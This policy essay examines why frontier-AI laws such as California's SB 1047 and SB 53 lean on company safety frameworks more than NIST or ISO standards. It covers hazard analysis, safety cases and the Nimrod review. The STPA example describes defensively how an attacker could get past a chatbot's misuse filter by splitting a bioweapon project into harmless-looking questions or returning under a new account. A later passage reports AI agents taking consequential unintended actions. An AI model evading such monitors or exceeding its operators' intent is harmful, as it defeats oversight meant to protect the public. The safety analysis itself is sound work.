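The Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* describes this as part of a move away from AI safety and towards AI security. In June 2026 the administration issued Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to submit frontier models for a government assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The review is voluntary, and the order rules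 out mandatory licensing. Legislators cannot cite such a review as they would a written standard.

NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework, but the instructions it has received have little to do with catastrophic risk. According to an updated introduction to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* announces a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, which was at the concept note stage in April 2026. NIST has also drafted a profile on AI and cybersecurity, which adds priorities for AI to its existing cybersecurity framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. Such work may be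 useful to a hospital or an electricity company, but it does not replace the misuse guidelines.

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues were still making recommendations for a future international standard for frontier AI. ISO normally reviews a standard after five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 should come up for review in about December 2028. ISO and IEC could start a separate standard for frontier models sooner, but legislators had to write the laws of 2024 and 2025 without one.

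### The pacing problem

These dates seem at first to fit the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant argued that the problem arises because laws often assume that the technology they govern will stay the same, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to update those laws. One remedy he has written about often is "soft law", meaning standards, codes of conduct and other norms that create expectations without binding anyone.

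The argument is that standards bodies moved too slowly for frontier AI, while companies could update their safety frameworks quickly enough. ISO's five-year cycle fits this well, and Ziosi and colleagues put the review period for IEC standards at three to twelve years. Google DeepMind issued a second version of its framework after about nine months, Anthropic after thirteen and OpenAI after sixteen. Anthropic then made two smaller revisions in the spring of 2025 and a larger one in 2026. A company can also change a threshold as soon as its tests show that the old one makes no sense, while an ISO committee must reach consensus among many countries.

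NIST's record fits less well. NIST took about two years to write its original framework after Congress asked for one. But once Biden's order set a deadline, it produced a finished profile and a detailed draft on misuse in nine months, and a second draft less than six months later. None of the three companies moved that quickly from the first full version of its framework to the second. Work on the misuse guidelines stopped because of a change of president, and there is no sign that technical progress had made them obsolete.

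ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 three months after Anthropic's first scaling policy and before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so it was not especially late either. The difficulty was that the drafters of the AI standards, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, had in mind systems from before general-purpose models. This is closer to Marchant's first cause than to the second, since the standard was recent but its view of the technology was already outdated. European standards bodies had a separate problem with delays, even though EU law depended on their work.

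The pacing problem only partly explains the legislators' choice. A legislature that expects its statute to become outdated has a reason to refer to a document that someone else can update, but that reason applies to NIST's documents as much as to Anthropic's. The Federation of American Scientists counts both NIST's framework and companies' own AI principles as soft law. Colorado chose NIST and ISO documents, while California, in SB 53, chose documents that the companies write themselves.

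A company that can quickly correct a bad threshold can just as quickly relax an inconvenient one. The slow consensus process of a standards committee partly protects against this. If legislators chose company frameworks for their flexibility, they needed some other check on how companies used that flexibility.

### The Oxford comparison

Besides speed, legislators may have preferred the company frameworks because they suited the danger better. The most careful test of this is a comparison by Ziosi and colleagues, led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards, and found serious gaps in both the frameworks and the standards. The 23 authors included people from standards organisations as well as Campos, so the paper's criticism of the companies'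 thresholds is not wholly independent of his.

They found that the standards offer a more complete way of reasoning about risk. Like Campos, they noted that company frameworks usually start from a fixed list of dangers, whereas a standard describes how to search for new ones. They also found that the companies' thresholds are only weakly linked to any level of severity or likelihood, and that companies often don't make clear how they combine the results of several methods.

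One example is the reuse of old evidence. Under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, a manufacturer may rely on the analysis of a similar device only after systematically checking how the differences could create hazards. AI companies similarly compare a new model with an earlier one to decide how thoroughly to test it. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the companies check the differences in the same way, and acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they publish.

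They found that the companies' frameworks include practices the general standards lack. Anthropic and Microsoft use a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needs a fuller one, which saves effort when a developer must watch for many dangers. Google DeepMind tries to equip a model with extra software during testing, so that the result reflects what somebody could build with it. Some frameworks provide for outside stress-testing and for reporting serious incidents. These frameworks also name safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release, that rarely appear in ISO/IEC 23894.

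The companies' documents are often clearer about what to do with a result. Meta links its thresholds to three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release. Under ISO 31000, an organisation might do nothing further, consider treatments, gather more information or keep its existing controls. These options suit a standard that any organisation can use, but they give legislators little to turn into enforceable rules.

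Ziosi and colleagues conclude that future standards should combine the two. A developer would keep the companies' tests and safeguards, but justify each threshold and state the severity and likelihood it represents. NIST's first misuse draft had already done some of this. A finished version might have given legislators an official document specific enough for frontier models but still familiar to risk managers.

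The comparison is limited as evidence about the laws because it covers what documents require, not which approach prevents more harm. It also mostly omits ISO/IEC 42001, the ISO standard that Colorado cited by name.

### Colorado, Texas and Montana

State legislators cited standards in laws on other subjects. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes several laws that give the same standards different legal effects.

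Colorado's AI Act of 2024 aims mainly to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to offer someone a job, a loan or a home. In its original form, the act required "deployers", the organisations that use such systems, to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. It also gave deployers and developers an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant escape liability even if the accusation is true. Following one of the frameworks could help them use this defence in a case brought by the state's attorney general.

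Following a standard was therefore both a duty and a form of protection for a Colorado deployer, while in Texas it is only a protection. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 gives an affirmative defence to developers and deployers that comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one. A company does not break the law by ignoring NIST, but it may have a weaker defence if the state sues it for something else.

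Montana's law is narrower, applying only when AI helps to run critical infrastructure. It requires the deployer to have a risk management framework that considers outside standards, which is a weaker requirement than following them. An operator could presumably read NIST's advice, explain why part of it did not suit its equipment, and do something different.

Colorado's references to standards may not last. A state working group later proposed revising the act to remove them, which would also remove the benchmark for deployers' programmes and the defence that depended on it. Colorado was the first state to cite NIST and ISO in a general AI law and also the first to consider removing those citations, so the proposal weakens the counter-case a little.

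Colorado wrote its law to prevent discrimination, but the White House later told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework that the law cited. Nothing suggests that this caused the proposed revision. But when a state relies on the current version of a federal document, the federal government can change that document. A state that wants to regulate frontier models more strictly than the federal government does would run the same risk.

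Standards can matter in court even where no statute mentions them. Fryc notes that American courts in negligence cases have long accepted industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care involves. Following a standard is not always enough. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (Tennessee Supreme Court, 2008), the manufacturer had followed industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people or correct it. A frontier developer could face the same argument if its own tests revealed a danger that no published standard covered.

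### Deployed systems and frontier models

Colorado could use general standards because it did not need them to identify the harm. Its act is about discrimination, which existing law already defines in some detail. NIST and ISO only had to describe how a careful organisation looks for problems, assigns responsibility and keeps records, which a management system standard does well.

A law meant to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack needs the document it cites to say which abilities are dangerous, how to test for them and what must happen if a model has them. Reviewing the developer's procedures after an attack would be too late. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves all of this to the developer. Company frameworks at least provided a format for answering these questions, even where the answers were vague.

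The standards also depend on an organisation knowing what its system is for. An employer that uses AI to sort job applications knows the job, the applicants and the number of people it rejects from each group, so it can measure the system's errors and decide whether to keep using it. A frontier developer sells one model for millions of uses, many of which it has never thought of. NIST's framework describes tolerable risk as "application and use-case specific", and Ziosi and colleagues consider it uncertain how a developer of general-purpose models should define the context. Montana's law shows that the severity of the harm is not the main obstacle to applying the standards. A failure in critical infrastructure could be disastrous, but the operator knows which equipment the AI controls and what happens if it stops.

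The bills that Fryc surveyed follow this division closely. A Washington bill on automated decisions would presume that a developer complies with the law if it follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A New York bill on the same subject would require programmes to conform to NIST's framework or another standard that the attorney general designates. New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, only requires developers to disclose how they handle outside standards. The same legislature was therefore considering NIST's framework while it worked on both subjects, but gave it much less weight for frontier models. This makes it hard to believe that the drafters of frontier laws had never heard of the alternatives.

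The kind of company being regulated probably mattered too. A law on hiring or lending can apply to thousands of organisations that have never written an AI policy, and a ready-made standard saves them from having to devise one. A frontier law applies to a few developers, many of which had already promised at Seoul to publish their own frameworks. For these companies, a reference to NIST would have added a second document on top of their own framework.

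But poor fit cannot fully explain why standards play a minor role in frontier laws. A legislature could have required developers to meet ISO/IEC 42001 as a minimum and added capability thresholds. This would have cost companies of this size fairly little, and it would have required audits and management reviews, which some company frameworks lacked. NIST's misuse guidelines fitted best, but they were still a draft during the debates of 2024 and had lost their legal basis by the time California passed SB 53 in 2025.

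Legislators have left room for better standards. SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether and how they use national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Fryc found that later frontier bills in other states use similar general phrases without naming NIST or ISO, and that some would require developers to incorporate the standards as well as report on them. Two Illinois bills would also require any later amendments or rules under them to consider outside standards, so a finished frontier standard could gain legal force there without a new statute.

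## Hazard analysis and safety cases: what safety engineers offered legislators

Safety engineers had methods ready long before anyone thought of a standard for frontier AI. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). People trained in such methods were writing about AI before Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and some of their advice went directly to the US government.

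### Proposals from 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, drew lessons for AI from system safety. This branch of engineering looks for the causes of accidents in the whole system, including its operators and managers, not only in its broken parts.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (March 2023), Heidy Khlaaf, then a safety engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected to the way AI researchers were borrowing engineers' terms. In her field, safety means that a system does not harm people or its surroundings, even when it does exactly what its designers intended. AI researchers often called a model safe if it followed human intentions. Khlaaf regarded that as an ordinary design requirement, which a harmful system could also meet.

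Khlaaf also warned against copying the wrong engineering methods. Fault trees and similar techniques come from hardware, where parts wear out at random and engineers know roughly how often. Software fails systematically, because the same flaw produces the same failure until someone changes the design. This objection applies to the fault tree for the novice with a biological weapon, at least in the branch where the safeguards fail.

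Khlaaf's main proposal was to borrow the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars. This is a written description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work, since a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf wanted developers to describe general-purpose models in the same way and to assess the risks of each intended application separately. She considered risk assessment "intractable" without such limits, because a general model has too many uses. She pointed out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

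Her employer, Trail of Bits, presented these ideas to the US government in *ToB NTIA Comments*, its response to a consultation on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The agency had asked whether accountability practices could achieve anything without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. Trail of Bits replied that they could, but only by testing claims that a developer had already specified.

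In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (July 2023), Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They strongly recommended three: classifying risks, collecting expert forecasts in several rounds, and plotting likelihood against consequence. They only "encouraged" companies to use STPA, a form of hazard analysis that Khlaaf had also recommended. They warned that the ten techniques would not be enough for catastrophic risks and that companies also needed to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Even researchers sympathetic to the older methods were therefore offering them as a supplement to the tests on which scaling policies would soon rely. They were also writing for companies, so a legislator would have had to turn their advice into legal duties.

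### STPA on a deployed chatbot

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure to keep a process within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages.

Suppose a company offers a chatbot to the public. A filter screens the chatbot's answers, and staff can suspend the account of anyone who seems to be trying to make a biological weapon.

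1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts name the loss they want to prevent, which is mass death from a biological attack. They then name a hazard, a state of the system that would lead to this loss in the worst circumstances. Here the hazard is that an attacker receives usable help. Reversing it gives a constraint: the system must not give an attacker usable help.
2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process. Managers set the rules, staff suspend accounts and the filter blocks answers. Information flows back when the filter flags a request to the staff and the staff report to the managers.
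3. **Unsafe control actions.** The analysts ask how each action could become dangerous. Staff might fail to suspend the attacker's account. They might suspend it and so prompt the attacker to return under a name nobody is watching. They might act too late, or lift the suspension too soon.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analysts look for causes. Staff might act too late because the attacker spreads the project over many harmless-looking questions, while the filter judges each answer separately. The flags might also have piled up after a product launch.

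In this last scenario, the filter works as specified and the staff follow their procedure. An analysis of failed parts or a test of the model's knowledge of biology would probably miss the problem. STPA leads to new requirements that the filter track a user's requests over time and that staff deal with a flag before a deadline.

The method depends on a boundary around the system. A company can draw one around its own chatbot, but the diagram becomes much harder to complete if thousands of other firms, each with its own users and checks, build products on the model. If the company publishes the model's weights, it can no longer suspend anyone's access.

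Because STPA assumes the worst circumstances, analysts can begin without a record of past failures, but they can't use it to show how often each scenario would occur. It also doesn't set a level of acceptable risk at which they could stop adding safeguards. A legislature could require developers to use STPA, but it would need some other rule for deciding whether a model was safe enough to release.

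Trials of STPA on AI have been encouraging but limited. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted the method into a guideline called PHASE and found that it could reveal sources of harm in how AI systems are developed and operated. Mylius found that STPA could identify causes that less structured methods might miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of capability thresholds and model tests. Mylius's trial used a scenario from another research paper, so it does not show how the method would perform inside a company.

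Hazard analysis may take only modest effort. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot examined the service's reliability, not catastrophic misuse of a model.

### A safety case for the same chatbot

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketched a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account could use. All five authors worked at GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and Schuett had written their review. The table adapts the 2024 sketch and adds what a developer would still have to establish.

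| Part | Example | What the developer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Public access online, with monitoring for misuse; a new case once improvements exceed a stated margin | A good idea of what millions of people will do with the model |
| Claim | The yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million | Agreement that this is the right limit |
| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause such harm, because it stays below a set of "red lines" | A reason why staying below the lines keeps the probability below the limit |
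| Evidence | Expert advice on the lines, capability tests, outside attempts to elicit dangerous behaviour, forecasts of later improvements | A history of incidents against which to check the estimate |

The argument is the hardest part. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to cause such an event with the model's help. For the yearly probability to stay below 1 in 10 million, the model must add less than 1 in 100 million to each person's chance of success.

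No experiment could show this directly. If nobody succeeds in *n* independent trials, the experimenters can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 in 100 million, they would need about 300 million trials.

Aircraft engineers can't observe a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, but they can calculate it from the failure rates of parts. AI developers have no similar data on would-be terrorists, so they can't calculate the risk from them in the same way.

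Buhl and colleagues presented their sketch as an illustration and did not claim that it would be adequate. They expected early safety cases to make qualitative claims, such as "no unacceptable risk", or to use capability thresholds as a substitute for measuring risk. Such a case could still be useful, because it has to justify for a specific system the thresholds in a safety framework that applies to the whole company. The developer would have to explain why a model below the threshold was safe enough, an explanation Campos had found missing from the scaling policies.

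Buhl and colleagues thought frontier AI suited this kind of regulation because safe practice was hard to specify in advance, developers knew more than regulators, and there were only a few companies, most of which could afford the work. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it grants certain licences. But their October 2024 paper also gave legislators a reason to postpone requiring safety cases, acknowledging that regulators might want to wait until they could explain clearly what they expected of developers.

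### What companies could measure

The best defence of the companies' choice came from the same research centre, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The paper distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might allow the chance of criminals using the model to cause a given amount of damage to rise by no more than a set number of percentage points.

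A developer can check a capability threshold by testing the model. To check a risk threshold, it also needs estimates about attackers and their targets, and nobody has all the information needed to make them. Companies know how people use their models, while governments hold intelligence about possible attackers. Companies also have a reason to make their estimates low if a high one would stop a release.

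There is no standard limit on acceptable risk, even in older industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The permitted probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country, so legislatures had no usual figure to copy.

The researchers advised using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Someone would decide how much risk was acceptable, trace how a model could cause harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. Companies would base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improved. The researchers thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set the risk limits.

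Companies mostly adopted only the last part of this procedure, without estimating how likely a disaster was. Koessler and colleagues pointed out that skipping this estimate could even make a threshold too strict, because other obstacles might stop an attacker. They approved of regulators using training computation, but only as a first filter, because it is a poorer guide to risk than the model's abilities.

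This is good evidence for technical fit as an explanation. A legal duty is easier to enforce if someone can test whether a developer has met it, and tests of capability were more advanced than estimates of risk. But this argument favors capability thresholds only over numerical risk limits. It does not explain why legislators let companies choose the thresholds, since a regulator could have set them. It also does not rule out requiring a hazard analysis, which does not need a numerical estimate of risk.

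### The engineers' reply

Khlaaf returned to the subject in April 2025 in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accused AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", arguing that they had kept the engineers' words but discarded the limits on risk that gave those words their meaning.

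Khlaaf and Myers West contrasted this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and leave the public's representatives to decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people a year and a design target of 0.1 deaths per million. These numbers were open to challenge, but the public could at least see what Starr was proposing. Khlaaf and Myers West argued that AI companies were both estimating the risk and deciding how much of it other people should bear.

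Khlaaf and Myers West gave the term "safety case" as one example. Engineers use a safety case to show that a system meets a limit, which normally comes from a separate analysis of acceptable risk. But in Google DeepMind's framework, the safety case helped set the target for the safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West objected that this confused choosing a limit with showing that a system meets it.

They also criticised Anthropic's plan for an "affirmative case" that its models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because Anthropic had not defined the phrase precisely or attached a probability to it. The companies' frameworks had no equivalent of the "safety integrity levels" used for industrial safety systems, which limit how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. The limit ranges from at most once in ten times at the weakest level to at most once in 10,000 at the strictest.

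The criticism of the terms is convincing, but the proposed alternative is less useful against someone who misuses a public chatbot. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote mainly about military AI, where an armed force can specify what a system is for. They considered misuse a familiar problem but did not count a model's general capabilities as hazards in the traditional sense. Integrity levels are also hard to apply here, because a filter might stop 99% of known attacks and then fail almost every time once somebody publishes a new one.

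Khlaaf had acknowledged some of these difficulties in 2023, writing that tolerable risk was hard to determine because nobody could quantify the failures of machine-learning models as engineers did for older systems. Many ways of checking software also did not apply to these models, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

Khlaaf and the GovAI researchers therefore agreed about much of the problem. The GovAI researchers recommended measuring abilities until better estimates of risk were available, while Khlaaf wanted developers to define and assess each use. Taken literally, Khlaaf's approach would make it very difficult to release a chatbot that people could use for any purpose they thought of. Few legislators wanted to restrict chatbots that much, which probably made the companies' approach more attractive.

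### Paper safety and the Nimrod

Other safety engineers thought the companies could use safety cases properly but had started them too late in a model's life. Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, objected to arguments that a model was safe because tests before release had found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. The safety case for an AI model should begin before training, cover decisions such as which data to use, and continue until the developer withdraws the model.

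They feared that safety cases would otherwise become "paper safety", documents written to confirm decisions already made. A British example was the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod surveillance aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had recently prepared it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died.

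Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. Many of the people who prepared the actual safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They treated it as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved.

The Nimrod had a defined job, decades of operating experience and an outside adviser. A new AI model's uses are much less certain, it has no comparable history, and the company writing its safety case usually wants to release it. If the team behind the Nimrod safety case could persuade themselves that the aircraft was safe, AI developers could surely persuade themselves that their models are.

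Haddon-Cave suggested calling safety cases "risk cases", to make people look for danger instead of reassurance. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered replacing safety cases with risk cases but decided against it. An influential paper on AI later recommended using both together. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by many governments, repeated the recommendation but left out most of this history.

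Safety engineers disagree about safety cases, so a legislator who asked them for advice would not have received a single agreed answer. Buhl and colleagues list Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, among critics who fear that safety cases create false confidence. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents, partly because major accidents are rare.

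### Where the terms went

The term "safety case" came into wider use than "hazard analysis". The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, made safety cases one of its research subjects in 2024. Its researchers then published outlines that developers could adapt, including one for a model claimed to lack the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues found that this outline gives no argument connecting its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

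Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safety cases to their frameworks. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, also discussed them. The definitions of a safety case in both documents come from two 2024 AI papers, one by Buhl and colleagues.

Hazard analysis was much less popular. In 2025 Mylius found, as Campos had earlier, that the company frameworks included no systematic search for hazards. They mentioned only workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts.

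Legislators adopted even less. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to document their safety procedures, but none requires a safety case. Some proposals did use the word "hazard". An early version of SB 1047 referred to a "hazardous capability", although engineers normally use "hazard" for a state of the system, not an ability of the model. A 2026 proposal in Washington included a scale of hazards.

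One likely reason is that a safety case needs a regulator with the expertise to find its mistakes and the power to reject it. A state can require a company to publish a framework without creating such a regulator. Buhl and colleagues identified the need to build this capacity as one of the main obstacles to using safety cases in regulation. The problem is more institutional than technical, because governments would need capable regulators even if the methods for assessing AI were perfect.

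### The missing British bill

Britain seemed the country most likely to overcome that obstacle. It had long experience with safety cases in several industries, and an institute there was already adapting them to AI. In July 2024 the new Labour government also committed in principle to an AI law in the King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans to introduce. Deniston, Edwards and Bond, in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, quoted its intention to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The speech did not say what the requirements would be.

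No such bill followed. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) reported that the government had left an AI bill out of its next programme, announced on 13 May 2026. DLA Piper's *UK The King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) found that ministers had instead put AI measures into bills on other subjects. One bill would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions.

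Events that summer renewed the pressure for a law. In September, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about several incidents in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators had not intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He said that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported such incidents. The agents had chosen their own ways of completing tasks, often over hours or days with little supervision. STPA is meant to find problems of this kind, in which a system causes harm through its interactions even though no part has obviously failed.

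*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the UK government was still divided over how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. A few days later, the government announced changes to existing legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

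In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. What was missing included definitions of acceptable harm, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and evidence of safety before release. Together these would supply much of what a safety case needs. The committee also wanted the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, as Starr had recommended. The AI Security Institute could not fill the gaps alone, because it depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and had no regulatory powers.

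Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, made a similar case in December. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Metreweli called for independent researchers to examine advanced models before release and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. The institute had £80 million a year for its work, while Metreweli estimated worldwide AI spending at more than £2 trillion.

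Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law requiring independent tests. He feared that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to frontier models, most of which came from the US and China. The government would instead seek international safeguards during its G20 presidency in 2027. Reynolds's objection applies equally to a law based on the companies' own thresholds, so it doesn't show that safety cases were technically unsuitable.

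## California's SB 1047: a bill that began with NIST guidance and hazardous capabilities

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, five months after SB 294, which had only stated aims. The first version relied on official guidance and standards at least as much as on promises that AI companies had already made, though supporters presented it as a law about those promises. That version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to check their models for any "hazardous capability" and follow "covered guidance" from NIST, standards organisations and others. By the time the Legislature passed the bill at the end of August, both terms had been removed, and developers only had to "consider" NIST's advice. The "safety and security protocol", a document that each developer would write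 for itself, remained through every round of amendments.

### Hazardous capabilities in the first version

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same number as in President Biden's executive order, and to models that performed about as well. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. The harms were:

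- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in a way that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

Under SB 1047, a model would have a hazardous capability if it made it significantly easier for a novice to produce a biological weapon that could kill many people. OpenAI similarly asks whether a model gives novices "counterfactual" assistance. The word "hazardous" came from safety engineering, but the bill used it for the companies' concept of a capability threshold and did not require a hazard analysis.

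The bill did change who set the threshold. It defined the dangerous capabilities in law, with dollar amounts, instead of leaving that to each company.

Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A developer could make this determination if, for example, the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than an older model that clearly had no such capability. The developer would certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

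A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model, but only after securing the weights, making sure it could shut the model down, following all covered guidance and writing a safety and security protocol. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. After training, it would test the model and try again to rule out a hazardous capability.

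The protocol had to name the tests and results that would rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to describe the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. METR's outline of a scaling policy has much the same components. In two places the drafters called the protocol "the policy". They may have had scaling policies in mind, although legislators use that word for many things.

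### Why the clause on NIST was fragile

"Covered guidance" consisted of guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division, industry best practice, and any applicable safety standard from a standards organisation. Industry best practice included the precautions of developers with comparable models and practices that academic or nonprofit experts generally recognised. A developer that could not make the safety determination had to implement all the covered guidance.

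Much of this guidance did not exist when Wiener's office announced the bill. The announcement came on the day NIST launched its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which was to develop ways to measure and evaluate AI. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the office promised that the bill would help "codify those best practices in statute", although the consortium had only just begun its work. NIST published its first draft on the misuse of advanced models more than five months later. The Frontier Model Division, the other official source of guidance, would exist only if the bill became law.

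NIST's finished framework was a poor substitute because it was voluntary and set no limit on risk. An order to implement "all" of such a document is hard to obey or enforce.

The clause also depended on federal politics. NIST was writing its guidance for advanced models under Biden's executive order. The same announcement described the order's future as "in doubt" and gave this as a reason for California to act, so the bill relied on work that its author thought might stop.

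The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quotes a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The coalition complained that nobody could tell what would count as "industry best practices" or as a standards organisation. It wanted California to let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work first and then consider protocols based on the institute's standards.

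Wiener replied that the open wording was intentional, because it was not yet possible to specify every guideline or name the organisations that would write them. The committee had some sympathy with both sides. It wanted clear directions for developers and concrete benchmarks for prosecutors, and called the current language "arguably overly vague".

This exchange supports the explanation that frontier AI laws use companies' terms because standards were missing. A legislature cannot sensibly punish a company for ignoring a standard that nobody has published, but it can require the company to write a protocol straight away. Every month without federal guidance therefore made the protocol more important to the bill.

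### What changed between February and August

An early amendment to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) brought its definition of AI closer to NIST's. The 8 April version defined AI as "an engineered or machine-based system", a phrase that the Senate Judiciary Committee had borrowed from NIST's framework and combined with an international definition. The phrase remained in the bill through its final version.

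Eight days later the California Legislature narrowed the covered guidance. The amendments removed the standards of standards organisations and the practices recognised by academics and nonprofit experts, but kept guidance from NIST and the new Division, and the practices of other developers. Standards organisations reappeared in a weaker clause, which required other reasonably necessary measures "in light of" their guidance. The positive safety determination became a "limited duty exemption", which developers could choose whether to apply for.

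On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance", and added that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The bill now covered only models whose training computation cost more than $100 million.

The largest change in vocabulary came two weeks later, when amendments by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection deleted "hazardous capability", the limited duty exemption and "covered guidance". The committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), includes these amendments. The table traces the main terms to the enrolled bill, the final text that went to the governor.

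| February term | April | June | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hazardous capability" | Kept | Deleted; "critical harm" takes over | "Critical harm" |
| "Positive safety determination" | Becomes an optional "limited duty exemption" | Deleted | Absent |
| "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | Kept | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| "Covered guidance", which developers must implement | Loses standards organisations and outside experts | Deleted; developers "consider" official guidance and standards | Developers "consider" these and industry best practices |
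| Frontier Model Division | Kept | Placed under a new board | Abolished; an existing state agency issues guidance |
| "Safety and security protocol" | Kept | Kept | Kept; developers must also publish it, with redactions |

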